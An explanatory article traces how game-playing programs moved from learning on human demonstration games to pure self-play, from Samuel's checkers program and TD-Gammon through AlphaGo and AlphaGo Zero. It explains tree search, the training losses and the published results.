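# Game-playing AI without human demonstration data, from AlphaGo to AlphaZero

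## What does it mean for a game program to learn from human games?

For most of the history of computer chess and Go, programs owed much of their strength to human players. Experts told programmers what to look for in a position, and programmers later trained programs on records of expert games. AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, learned partly from such records and defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both from 2017, used no human games. They started with random moves and learned by playing millions of games against themselves. AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier AlphaGo, and AlphaZero beat leading chess and shogi programs.

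Researchers call records of skilled human play *demonstration data* when a program learns by imitating them.

### The games and their size

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A group of stones with no empty point next to it comes off the board. Chess players move six kinds of pieces on 64 squares and try to trap the opposing king. Games between strong players often end in a draw. Shogi, or Japanese chess, has the same aim on a 9-by-9 board, but players can later return the pieces they capture to the board as their own.

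Both players in these games see the whole state of play (*perfect information*), and one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss (which makes them *zero-sum*). There are no dice either. Every position therefore has a definite result if both sides play perfectly. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, write this result as v\*(s) for a position s, seen from the side whose turn it is. If the game is over, v\*(s) is simply the outcome, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Otherwise:

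v\*(s) = the maximum, over all legal moves a, of −v\*(the position after a)

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player.

In principle, a computer could play perfectly by applying this rule backwards from every possible ending, but chess and Go have too many possible move sequences for any computer to check. A game with b legal moves per position that lasts d moves has roughly b^d sequences. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 turns, which gives more than 10^123 sequences. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 turns, which gives more than 10^359.

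A program can shorten its search in two ways. It can stop after a few moves and estimate which player is ahead, or it can examine only some of the legal moves. Both require guessing, and how well the program plays depends on how good its guesses are.

A position's *value* is the estimate of the expected result from it. AlphaGo's values ran from −1 to +1, and the program resigned when even its best move had a value below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning. A *policy* assigns a probability to each possible move. At the start of a chess game, White has 20 legal moves, and a sensible policy might put 40% on advancing the king's pawn two squares and a fraction of a percent on advancing a pawn at the edge of the board.

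### Two ways of looking ahead

Chess engines traditionally used *alpha-beta search*, which skips lines that cannot change the choice of move. Suppose an engine has found a move that guarantees a score of +2. It then tries a second move and finds that the opponent has a reply that limits the score to +1. The second move is already worse than the first, so the engine skips the opponent's remaining replies.

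Alpha-beta pruning greatly reduces the number of positions a program must evaluate. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) gives the example of a checkers program with eight moves available at each position. With alpha-beta, the program could look about ten moves ahead by evaluating 66,000 positions, which would take about five minutes. Without it, searching to the same depth would require about a billion positions and more than 1,000 hours. These figures assume that the search always tries the best move first. Real searches don't always do this, but Samuel still estimated a practical reduction by a factor of a thousand or more. Even alpha-beta search therefore benefits from a good guess about which moves deserve attention.

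On each pass, *Monte Carlo tree search* follows one of the most promising sequences of moves examined so far, adds a new position at the end, estimates its value and updates the average value of every move along the way. Older Go programs made the estimate by playing the game out with quick, partly random moves and recording who won. This randomness is why the method is named after Monte Carlo, a town known for its casino.

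The search chooses which move to explore next by taking each move's average and adding a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. In AlphaGo the bonus was proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. A move with P = 0.4 begins with a bonus of 0.4 (times a constant), which falls to 0.1 after three visits. By then the search keeps exploring the move only if its results are good. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most.

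### Three routes for human knowledge

Both searches need values for positions and, usually, preferences among moves. People can supply these by writing rules, providing games to imitate, or, less directly, designing a method for the program to learn them.

Chess programs relied mainly on written rules. A *handcrafted evaluation* is a scoring formula whose features people have chosen, such as material and the safety of the king. The simplest version counts a pawn as 1, a knight as 3 and a rook as 5, so a player with a rook against a knight is 2 points ahead. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, used a far more elaborate formula of this kind. The approach is limited because somebody has to put the knowledge into words. Samuel consulted some of the best checkers players in the world and found them "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game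 in words".

Imitation avoids that difficulty because the experts only have to play. The usual technique is *supervised learning*, which trains a neural network to reproduce given answers. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a board position into an output such as a list of move probabilities. If Black played in the upper right corner in an online game between two strong Go players, the training procedure shifts the weights a little so that the network gives that move a higher probability in that position. It repeats this for millions of positions. The human's move is treated as the right answer even when it was a mistake.

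Gerald Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, saw copying human experts as a weakness. Over 20 years, backgammon and Othello experts had come to reject beliefs they had once held almost unanimously. A program that copied the earlier experts would have copied their errors too.

In *reinforcement learning*, the program learns from a reward for the outcome, without being shown the right move. A Go program might get +1 for a won game, −1 for a lost one and nothing before the end. It is hard to work out which of the hundred or more moves contributed to the result. The method also needs an *automatic check*, a procedure that scores the result without human judgement. In Go, the rules provide one.

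The games a program learns from can come from *self-play*, in which it plays itself or its earlier versions. A program can use both self-play and human examples. The first AlphaGo imitated human moves and then improved by playing itself.

A program that learns only from self-play still contains a good deal of human design. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list what they built into AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017): the complete rules, a way of scoring finished games, a network suited to the board's grid, and the fact that a Go position means the same when rotated or reflected. They also borrowed the network's general structure from image recognition. The paper's title is accurate if "human knowledge" means only human games and advice about good play.

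### Self-play before AlphaGo

Game programs were learning from self-play long before 2017. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program that learned, in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than Samuel did. In one of his procedures, two copies of the program played each other. The first copy adjusted its evaluation function after every move, while the second kept its own fixed. Whenever the first copy won, Samuel gave its evaluation function to the second.

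But Samuel chose the features the program could use, such as the number of squares to which a player could move, and left it to learn how much each one counted and whether it was good or bad. By 1967 the program used about 27 features. It still stopped improving after a point, which Samuel blamed on the list of features, and he had found no effective way for the program to invent its own. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his games against it by mail and drew a hurried game in person. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, exaggerated accounts of a single win by the program in 1962 left the public with the false impression that checkers was a solved game.

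Backgammon provided a better test, because Tesauro built one program from expert games and another from self-play. Neurogammon, which learned from recorded expert games and used handcrafted features, played at a strong intermediate level and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon started with random weights and learned by playing itself. After each move, the training procedure shifted the program's previous estimate of its chances of winning towards its new estimate. If the program had put its chances at 60% and a move later put them at 50%, the procedure lowered the earlier estimate slightly. At the end of the game, it used the actual result in place of a new estimate.

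Tesauro first gave the network only the number of checkers on each point of the board. It began by playing so aimlessly that games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. After 200,000 games, the best of these networks was about as strong as Neurogammon. After he added Neurogammon's handcrafted features, the program surpassed all its predecessors. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

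Self-play had replaced the recorded games, but the features still raised the program from intermediate to world-class play. Silver and colleagues later called its backgammon *superhuman*, meaning stronger than the best human players. Tesauro's match results show it was closer to parity with them, although Robertie thought the program would be the favourite in a long session because it never tired.

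It was far from obvious that this would carry over from backgammon to chess or Go. Tesauro suspected that the dice had helped by forcing the program into varied positions. Without them, a program might explore a narrow range of games and settle on a terrible strategy that worked only because it was playing itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. He also expected beginners' rules of thumb, such as "this point is good", to be less useful in chess and Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it.

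Self-play had mixed results over the next two decades. Two Go programs that used it, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only weak amateur level. The chess program Meep started from random weights, trained by self-play and won 13 of 15 games against international masters (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). But it evaluated positions using handcrafted features, as did the other strong self-play programs of the period, including those for checkers, Othello and Scrabble. Before AlphaGo Zero, no program had reached the top level of a major board game using only self-play and the rules.

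### Measuring strength

Comparisons between programs usually rely on *Elo* ratings, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. Silver and colleagues rated the European Go champion Fan Hui at 2,908 and the strongest version of their 2016 program, AlphaGo, at 3,140. That gap of 232 points gives AlphaGo an expected score of 79%, and it won eight of their ten games (all five formal ones and three of the five informal ones). The close match is not independent evidence, because those ten games were used to calculate the ratings. Their paper prints the formula with the exponential function instead of a power of 10, but its example, 79% for a gap of 230 points, is correct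 only with a power of 10.

An Elo rating means little outside the group of players and playing conditions that produced it. Frequent draws also compress rating differences, so a 100-point gap in top-level chess does not represent the same difference in skill as a 100-point gap in Go.

### The main systems

DeepMind's researchers named two early versions of AlphaGo after the professionals they beat.

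- **Deep Blue (1997):** beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov with a handcrafted evaluation and alpha-beta search.
- **AlphaGo Fan (October 2015):** beat Fan Hui 5–0 after learning from human games and then from self-play.
- **AlphaGo Lee (March 2016):** beat Lee Sedol 4–1 with larger networks and a similar method.
- **AlphaGo Master (January 2017):** won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals; it shared AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm but started from human games and kept some handcrafted features.
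- **AlphaGo Zero (2017):** learned Go from self-play alone and beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.
- **AlphaZero (December 2017):** applied a more general form of the same method to chess, shogi and Go, in a preliminary paper.
- **AlphaZero (December 2018):** the full account of the program, in the journal *Science*.

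## How did the first AlphaGo use human games?

The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 went through four rounds of training. The first two produced policies that imitated human moves: a slow, accurate one and a fast, less accurate one. The third improved a copy of the accurate policy through self-play, and the fourth used self-play games to train a network that estimated values. Because the self-play started from a policy that imitated human moves, human games had some influence on all four rounds.

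### Imitating human moves

Silver and colleagues took their examples from the KGS Go Server, where people play Go online. They used 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on that server (dan ranks are for advanced players). One side had a handicap in more than a third of the games. These were amateur games, so AlphaGo did not start from the best human play.

The games supplied 29.4 million positions, each paired with the move the human chose. The team kept a million positions for testing and trained a 13-layer network on the rest, along with their rotations and reflections. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). For a position s in which the human played move a, the training procedure changed the network's weights σ in proportion to:

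∂ log p_σ(a|s) / ∂σ

Here p_σ(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to the human's move. Each update raises this probability, and the update is larger when the network had rated the move as unlikely.

On the test positions, the network's top choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time. The best result from any other research group was 44.4%, reported in Clark and Storkey's *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014). Four of AlphaGo's developers had already reached 55% in Maddison, Huang and colleagues' *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), so the advance was less sudden than the comparison with other groups makes it look. Accuracy also depends on the games used for testing. Clark and Storkey got 44.4% on one collection and 41.1% on another.

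In its matches, AlphaGo used a smaller, faster network than the one that scored 57.0%. The match network scored 55.4% and took about 5 milliseconds per position. The 57.0% network averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds. Without any search, the slower network won 69% of its games against the faster one. When both networks were used with AlphaGo's search, the slower one won only 5%, because its search could examine far fewer positions in the same time.

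Even the faster network was too slow to play thousands of games to the end while AlphaGo chose a move. For these playouts, or rollouts, the team trained a much simpler *rollout policy* on 8 million positions from human games played on Tygem, another Go server. Its inputs were small patterns of stones around the previous move and the candidate move, plus a few handcrafted features. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves, but it took just 2 microseconds to choose a move.

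### Improving the policy through self-play

In *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, chief executive Demis Hassabis (2016) wrote that the goal was to beat the best players, "not just mimic them".

The team therefore copied the imitating network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, which the procedure drew at random from a pool. Varying the opponent kept the network from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version. Each game ended with a reward z of +1 or −1. For every move a that the network had played in a position s, the procedure then changed the weights ρ in proportion to:

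z × ∂ log p_ρ(a|s) / ∂ρ

The update rule is almost the same as for imitation, except that the moves come from the network's own games and the result decides the direction of the change. Every move the network played becomes more likely after a win and less likely after a loss, even the good moves in a lost game. The method works because good moves appear more often in won games than in lost ones, and this difference adds up over the 1.28 million games played during one day of training.

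The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the imitating network. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The 2014 network of Maddison and colleagues had won only 11% against Pachi, but much of the improvement came before the self-play. In a separate tournament, the imitating network alone won 55% of its games against Pachi running 400,000 simulations per move.

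### Why the value network needed self-play games

The last network estimated a position's value. It was trained to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the game's result. When it was trained on the KGS games, each of which came with a result, it did much worse on test positions, where its average squared error was 0.37, than on the positions used for training, where the error was 0.19.

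The network had memorised game results, a kind of failure known as *overfitting*. The average KGS game contains about 184 positions. Each differs from the next by one stone, and all share the same winner. If Black won a game, the network could reduce its training error by recognising the game and memorising its winner, without learning why Black was ahead. Using one position per game would have removed the repetition but left only 160,000 examples.

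Self-play could supply as many games as the team had computing time for, and Silver and colleagues generated 30 million. In each game, the imitating network played the opening moves up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one random legal move, and the improved network played both sides to the end. The team kept only the position just after the random move and the final result. The first part of the game provided variety, and the stronger play afterwards made the result a better indication of who had been ahead in that position.

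With these examples, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on test positions. The two are almost equal, so the network was no longer relying on memory. Comparing 0.234 with the earlier 0.37 is less informative, because 0.234 comes from self-play positions and 0.37 from human games.

Human games could still be useful for learning values. In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues trained a newer network on the KGS games to predict both the human's move and the winner. Its error in predicting the winner was 0.177 on training positions and 0.185 on test positions. During training, they gave this error only a hundredth of its usual weight. The trouble with human games in 2016 came from how the team used them, and self-play was one effective solution for a separate value network.

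### How the search combined the networks

During a game, AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. The imitating network provided the probability P for each move, which determined how much attention the move received at first. When the search reached a position at the edge of what it had explored, it evaluated the position in two ways. The value network gave an estimate v, and the rollout policy quickly played the game to the end, producing a result z of +1 or −1. AlphaGo combined them as follows:

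V = (1 − λ)v + λz

The team set λ to 0.5, which gave the value network and the rollout equal weight. If the value network gave a position 0.2 and the rollout ended in a win, the combined evaluation was 0.6. A single rollout provides little information, but the search averaged the results of thousands.

To find out how much each part of AlphaGo contributed, Silver and colleagues removed parts and ran a tournament between the resulting versions. Each version ran on a single machine with 5 seconds per move.

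| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| No value network | 2,416 |
| No rollouts | 2,177 |
| Simple pattern-based policy instead of the policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

AlphaGo's rating fell by 474 points without the value network, by 713 without the rollouts, and by 813 when the policy network was replaced. The two parts that had learned directly from human moves therefore mattered more than the one that had learned from self-play. These differences don't measure how much human data contributed, because the value network also depended partly on human games, through the policies that played its training games. The rollouts also helped partly because they reached the end of the game, where the rules give an exact score.

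### Why the weaker policy worked better in the search

AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy trained to imitate human moves than with the one improved by reinforcement learning, even though the improved policy won more than 80% of games between the two. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because humans choose from a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

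An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose the imitating policy gives two moves probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, while the improved policy gives them 0.97 and 0.01. After N visits, a move's bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is its probability. Suppose also that the two moves have equal averages. With the imitating policy, the search turns to the second move after one visit to the first, because 0.4/2 is less than 0.3. With the improved policy, the first move keeps the larger bonus until it has had 96 visits. If the second move is better, the search may find it too late.

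A policy that plays without search needs to rank the best move first, while a policy that guides a search needs to make sure that the good moves get examined. The improved policy was better at playing without search but, it seems, worse at guiding one. It never chose a move in AlphaGo's matches and instead generated games for training the value network. Its strength did help there, since a value network trained on its games worked better in AlphaGo than one based on the imitating policy.

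The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it separately or publish win rates for the comparison. The result also concerns only one form of self-play training, which pushes a policy towards the moves that win most often. It does not show whether a program could learn a sufficiently varied policy without human examples.

### The match against Fan Hui

Before the match, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It also won 77% of the games in which it gave Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, a four-stone handicap.

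A version of AlphaGo running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the European championship three years in a row. AlphaGo won all five formal games, the first by 2.5 points and the other four when Fan resigned. It was the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. Fan's only two wins came in informal games, where each player had just three 30-second periods, without the additional hour allowed in the formal games.

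The result did not show how AlphaGo would do against the best players. Fan ranked only 663rd in the world, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Game One Against World Go Champion* (2016).

### AlphaGo Lee and the match in Seoul

DeepMind changed the program over the following five months. The value network for AlphaGo Fan had learned from games that the improved policy played without search. For AlphaGo Lee, the value network learned from fast games that the complete program, including search, played against itself. The team repeated this several times. Each better value network made AlphaGo stronger, so it played better games for training the next one. In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues called this "an initial step" towards the method of AlphaGo Zero. The policy still learned first from human games.

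The same paper rated AlphaGo Fan at 3,144 and AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, which means the newer version would be expected to score about 97% against the older one. We can't tell how much of this improvement came from the new training games, because AlphaGo Lee also had larger networks, trained for longer, and ran on 48 of Google's specialised neural-network chips, which let it evaluate positions faster.

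Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional with 18 world titles, played AlphaGo in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won every game except the fourth. All five ended in resignation, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol illustrates where imitating human players could fall short. In its account of the match, Google put the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000. The company did not explain the calculation, but a policy trained on human moves produces estimates of this kind. If the number came from AlphaGo's policy, AlphaGo played the move despite that low estimate because its search had found good results for it.

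Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win, had the same estimate of 1 in 10,000. A search that gives a reply so little weight at first may examine it too late. That could help explain AlphaGo's loss, although Google did not say so.

In Byford's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future* (2016), an interview from the morning after the first game, Hassabis said DeepMind would try within a few months to train the program entirely by self-play, without human games. He expected training to take longer because the program would start by playing at random. He also said DeepMind could have done this earlier, but that it "wouldn't have made the program stronger".

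## How did AlphaGo Zero learn without human games?

On 18 October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that Hassabis had said it would try to build. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program "becomes its own teacher". A neural network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them, and training brings the network's next suggestions closer to the search's results. AlphaGo Zero's examples of good moves therefore came from its own search rather than from the human game records used to train the first AlphaGo.

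### One turn of the training loop

The first AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks. AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is a position and θ is the set of the network's weights. The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The output v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move.

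The network receives the current stone positions, those from the previous seven turns, and the colour of the player to move. It needs the earlier positions because Go forbids some repetitions, so the current stones don't always determine which moves are legal. It also needs the colour because White gets extra points for moving second. Silver and colleagues dropped the handcrafted features that earlier versions had also received.

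At the start, the weights are random, so p and v are meaningless. Training then repeats four steps:

1. In each position of a game against itself, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations. The probabilities p steer the search, and v evaluates the positions it reaches. Each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, and the list of these new probabilities is called π.
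2. The program chooses its move using π instead of p, and continues in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
3. For every position in the game, the program stores s, π and the result z. The result is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win, and −1 if that player lost.
4. The training procedure adjusts θ to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The adjusted network then guides new searches.

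Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The search then runs 1,200 simulations on the first move, 320 on the second and 80 on the third. Each move's share of the simulations gives π values of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, so training will raise the network's probability for the first move and lower it for the other two.

### How the search chooses which moves to examine

Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree. At every step, it takes the move a with the highest score:

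Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the move's average evaluation so far, P is its probability from the network, and N is its number of visits. ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and the constant c sets the weight of exploration. AlphaGo Zero evaluates new positions with the network alone, without the rollouts that the first AlphaGo used.

In an example with c = 1, move A has P = 0.6, Q = 0.10 and 10 visits, and move B has P = 0.1, Q = 0.05 and 1 visit. The square root of the 11 total visits is about 3.32.

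- A scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 3.32 / 11, or about 0.28.
- B scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.32 / 2, or about 0.22.

The search therefore examines A. Now suppose A has had 20 visits and neither average has changed. The total is 21 visits, and √21 is about 4.58.

- A scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 4.58 / 21, or about 0.23.
- B scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 4.58 / 2, or about 0.28.

The search now examines B. With these numbers, the two moves tie when A has had exactly 15 visits. A's bonus shrinks as A gets more visits, while B's bonus grows because the total number of visits rises and B's count stays the same. If B turns out well, its average goes up and the search visits it more. Otherwise the search soon goes back to A.

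DeepMind did not publish its value of c. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) got the best results with 1.5 among the values they tested for *ELF OpenGo*, Facebook's open-source reimplementation. If c is too low, the search neglects promising alternatives, and if it is too high, the search spreads its simulations too thinly to look far ahead.

### Keeping every move possible

The selection rule can miss a good move if the network gives it a tiny probability. If P is 0.0001 and c is 1, an unvisited move has a bonus of only 0.004 after 1,600 simulations, so the search will probably never try it. The move then gets no share of π, and training lowers its probability further, so a single early misjudgement could permanently keep the search from trying it.

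AlphaGo Zero counters this by adding random noise to the probabilities for the current position in its self-play games:

P = 0.75p + 0.25η

The noise η is a random list of probabilities that add up to 1. It comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate such lists, with a setting (0.03) that concentrates most of the noise on a few moves, which differ each time. If the neglected move gets η = 0.2, its P rises from 0.0001 to about 0.05. Its bonus is then 0.2 after 16 simulations and 0.3 after 36, which is enough to compete with moves A and B above. A bad move may get a few visits this way, but the search soon turns to other moves because the bad move's average is low.

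For the first 30 moves of each self-play game, AlphaGo Zero also picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, so a move with 20% of the visits has a 20% chance of being played. After that, it always plays the most visited move. The noise and the random choices add variety to its games, as Tesauro said the dice did in backgammon.

### What the network learns from each position

The training procedure changes the weights to reduce the following quantity, called the *loss*:

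(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² measures the error in predicting the winner. If the player to move went on to win, z is +1, so a prediction v of 0.2 gives an error of 0.64, and a prediction of 0.8 gives 0.04.

The term −π·log p measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. For each move, it multiplies the search's probability by the logarithm of the network's probability, then adds up the results and reverses the sign. In the earlier example, π was (0.75, 0.20, 0.05) and p was (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), so the term is about 1.12. If p matched π exactly, it would be about 0.69, the lowest possible value for that π.

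The term c‖θ‖² adds up the squares of all the weights and multiplies the sum by a small constant, c = 0.0001. (This c is unrelated to the one in the selection rule.) The term discourages large weights, which reduces the risk of overfitting.

Much of this training is still imitation. If π gives a probability of 1 to the move a human played, −π·log p becomes −log p for that move, the same quantity that the first AlphaGo's imitation training reduced. When Silver and colleagues trained a network on human games for comparison, they used the same formula with the human's move in place of π.

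In AlphaGo Zero, the search provides a separate training target for the policy in each position, and the result of the game trains only the value prediction. In the first AlphaGo's self-play training, by contrast, every update to the policy depended on who won the game.

AlphaGo Zero also trained on many positions from each game, which had led the 2016 value network to memorise results. A steady supply of new games reduced this problem. Each training batch came from the latest 500,000 games, and over the first run the program played about seven new games per batch. Tian and colleagues found that their own training suffered with far fewer than ten new games per batch, probably because of overfitting.

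### Why search can replace the human expert

A network judges a position from the current board, while a search can play out the moves that follow. Suppose the network gives a high probability p to a move that captures three stones but lets the opponent trap a larger group four moves later. This danger may be hard to recognise in advance, but once the search has played those four moves, the group is plainly lost and the value estimate v is low. The capture's average value falls, so the search runs more simulations on other moves, and its move probabilities π give the capture a smaller share than p did.

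After training on many such positions, the network gives similar captures a low probability from the start. The next search can then use its simulations for less obvious problems. Human games can also correct the network's choices, but their quality is fixed, while the search gets stronger whenever the network does.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed essentially the same method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They call the search the expert and the network its apprentice. They tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones, and measured each half of the loop.

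The first expert was an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with random playouts and 10,000 simulations per move. A network learned to imitate its choices in 400,000 positions. Without any search of its own, the network then played about as well as the expert, winning 87 of 162 games. When the network guided the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the original search. The network made the search about twice as slow, but doubling the original search's simulations raised its win rate only to 56%.

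Anthony and colleagues also compared training a network on the search's full distribution of visits with training it on only the chosen move. The two networks were almost equally good at predicting the chosen move, but the one trained on the full distribution was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equal, the visit counts reflect this, so training penalizes the network only slightly for confusing them and can focus on positions where the choice matters.

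The full distribution also keeps alternative moves available for later searches. This may explain why AlphaGo Zero avoided the problem with the first AlphaGo's self-play policy, which apparently favored a single move too heavily to guide a search well. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program can learn a useful policy for search without copying the variety in human play.

In another experiment, Anthony and colleagues compared their method with the reinforcement learning used in the first AlphaGo, starting both from the same network. Training on search results produced stronger play sooner and more consistent results across runs. These experiments used a 9-by-9 board and roughly a hundred-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's computation, so the benefit of learning from search did not depend on DeepMind's resources.

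However, search produces a better policy only if its value estimates are accurate enough, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out. If the network overrates a kind of position, the search will steer towards it, and training the network on π will reinforce the mistake. The results of the games can correct this only if the program, playing the other side, finds the moves that exploit the mistake. The overrated positions should then lead to more losses than the network predicts.

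By the end of its longer training run, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's 3,144. With five seconds of search per move, the rating was 5,185. Search could still find much better moves than the network alone, although the difference was probably smaller in training, when each search took only about 0.4 seconds.

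### Starting from random play

At first the network is random and its outputs don't help the search, so the first reliable information comes from the rules. Near the end of a game, some simulations reach a finished position, and the search uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate, v. The results of whole games also help, because even in random play some positions lead to more wins than others.

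This requires a way to score very messy games. The usual scoring rules assume that the players have settled the boundaries between their territories, which near-random players often fail to do. AlphaGo Zero used the Tromp–Taylor rules, which can score any final position mechanically. Games also ended automatically after 722 moves. Earlier Go programs had barred players from filling their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that protect a group from capture. AlphaGo Zero could play any legal move, so it had to learn to avoid filling its own eyes.

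There is only weak evidence that such a program learns the endgame first and the opening last. Tian and colleagues predicted this order, because knowledge would spread backwards from finished games, and tested for it in ELF OpenGo. The network did learn the first 60 moves later than the rest, but it learned the middle game and the endgame at almost the same rate, and an early overfitting problem caused some of the delay in the opening.

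To keep the training games useful, Silver and colleagues tested each new network before using it to generate them. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, both using search, and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. A network of equal strength would win that many by luck only about 2% of the time. The network they kept then generated the next 25,000 self-play games.

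The other precaution guarded against mistaken resignations. To save time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games it evaluated as lost, but if its evaluations were wrong, it could resign winnable games and the error would go undetected. The team therefore made it play 10% of its games to the end and used these to keep the rate of mistaken resignations below 5%. ELF OpenGo had this problem early in training. Its network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the games became less varied. Training on equal numbers of Black and White wins corrected this.

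### The two training runs

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random weights. The second network was about twice as deep as the first. The table gives network size in residual blocks, each of which has two layers and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
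| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Training batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul, after 36 hours. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months, and Hassabis had expected training without human games to take longer. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games of a match against AlphaGo Lee, with the same time limits as in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's neural-network chips (TPUs) for the match, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

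The program from the second run was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee and also beat AlphaGo Master.

AlphaGo Zero needed only four chips to play but far more to train. Silver and colleagues used 64 GPUs to adjust the network. They did not disclose how much hardware generated the self-play games, a step that probably took the most computation. Tian, Zitnick and colleagues estimated in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* that one GPU would need 15.5 years to generate the 4.9 million games of the first run. Generating them in three days would require almost 1,900 such GPUs running at once.

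The program also needed far more practice than a person. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would complete about 180,000 games, less than 4% of the number the program played in its first run.

ELF OpenGo provided independent evidence that the method works. An early version won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. The program had 50 seconds per move, while the humans had no time limit. The team had changed the code while training that version, so nobody could reproduce it exactly. But the team also trained a new network from random weights on 2,000 GPUs, and by the end of training it won 60% of its games against the early version.

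Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported steady progress, without the swings and forgetting that earlier researchers had warned about. In this second training run, however, ELF OpenGo's strength fluctuated considerably, even late in the run. Ratings based on games between successive versions hid a temporary decline, because a program can beat its immediate predecessor while getting worse against older versions.

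*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) later introduced KataGo, which learned about 50 times more efficiently than ELF OpenGo, measured by the number of positions the network had to evaluate. Much of the computation in the earlier runs was therefore unnecessary for learning Go through self-play.

### What AlphaGo Zero discovered, and when

Silver and colleagues examined games from different stages of the first run to see how the program developed. Fan Hui, the professional who had lost to the first AlphaGo, co-wrote the paper.

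After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its play showed the basics of territory, influence, and life and death (whether a group can avoid capture). A game played at 70 hours included several battles in different parts of the board, and White won by half a point.

The program also found many *joseki*, the standard sequences of moves that professionals play in the corners. Silver and colleagues recorded when five of them first appeared in self-play. A first appearance is weak evidence of understanding, since the program was playing about 68,000 games an hour and could produce a short sequence by chance. The sequences it played most often are more informative. Ten hours into training, it most often played a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it most often played a form of the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's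 corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals often played the same sequence, but AlphaGo Zero later switched to a new variation.
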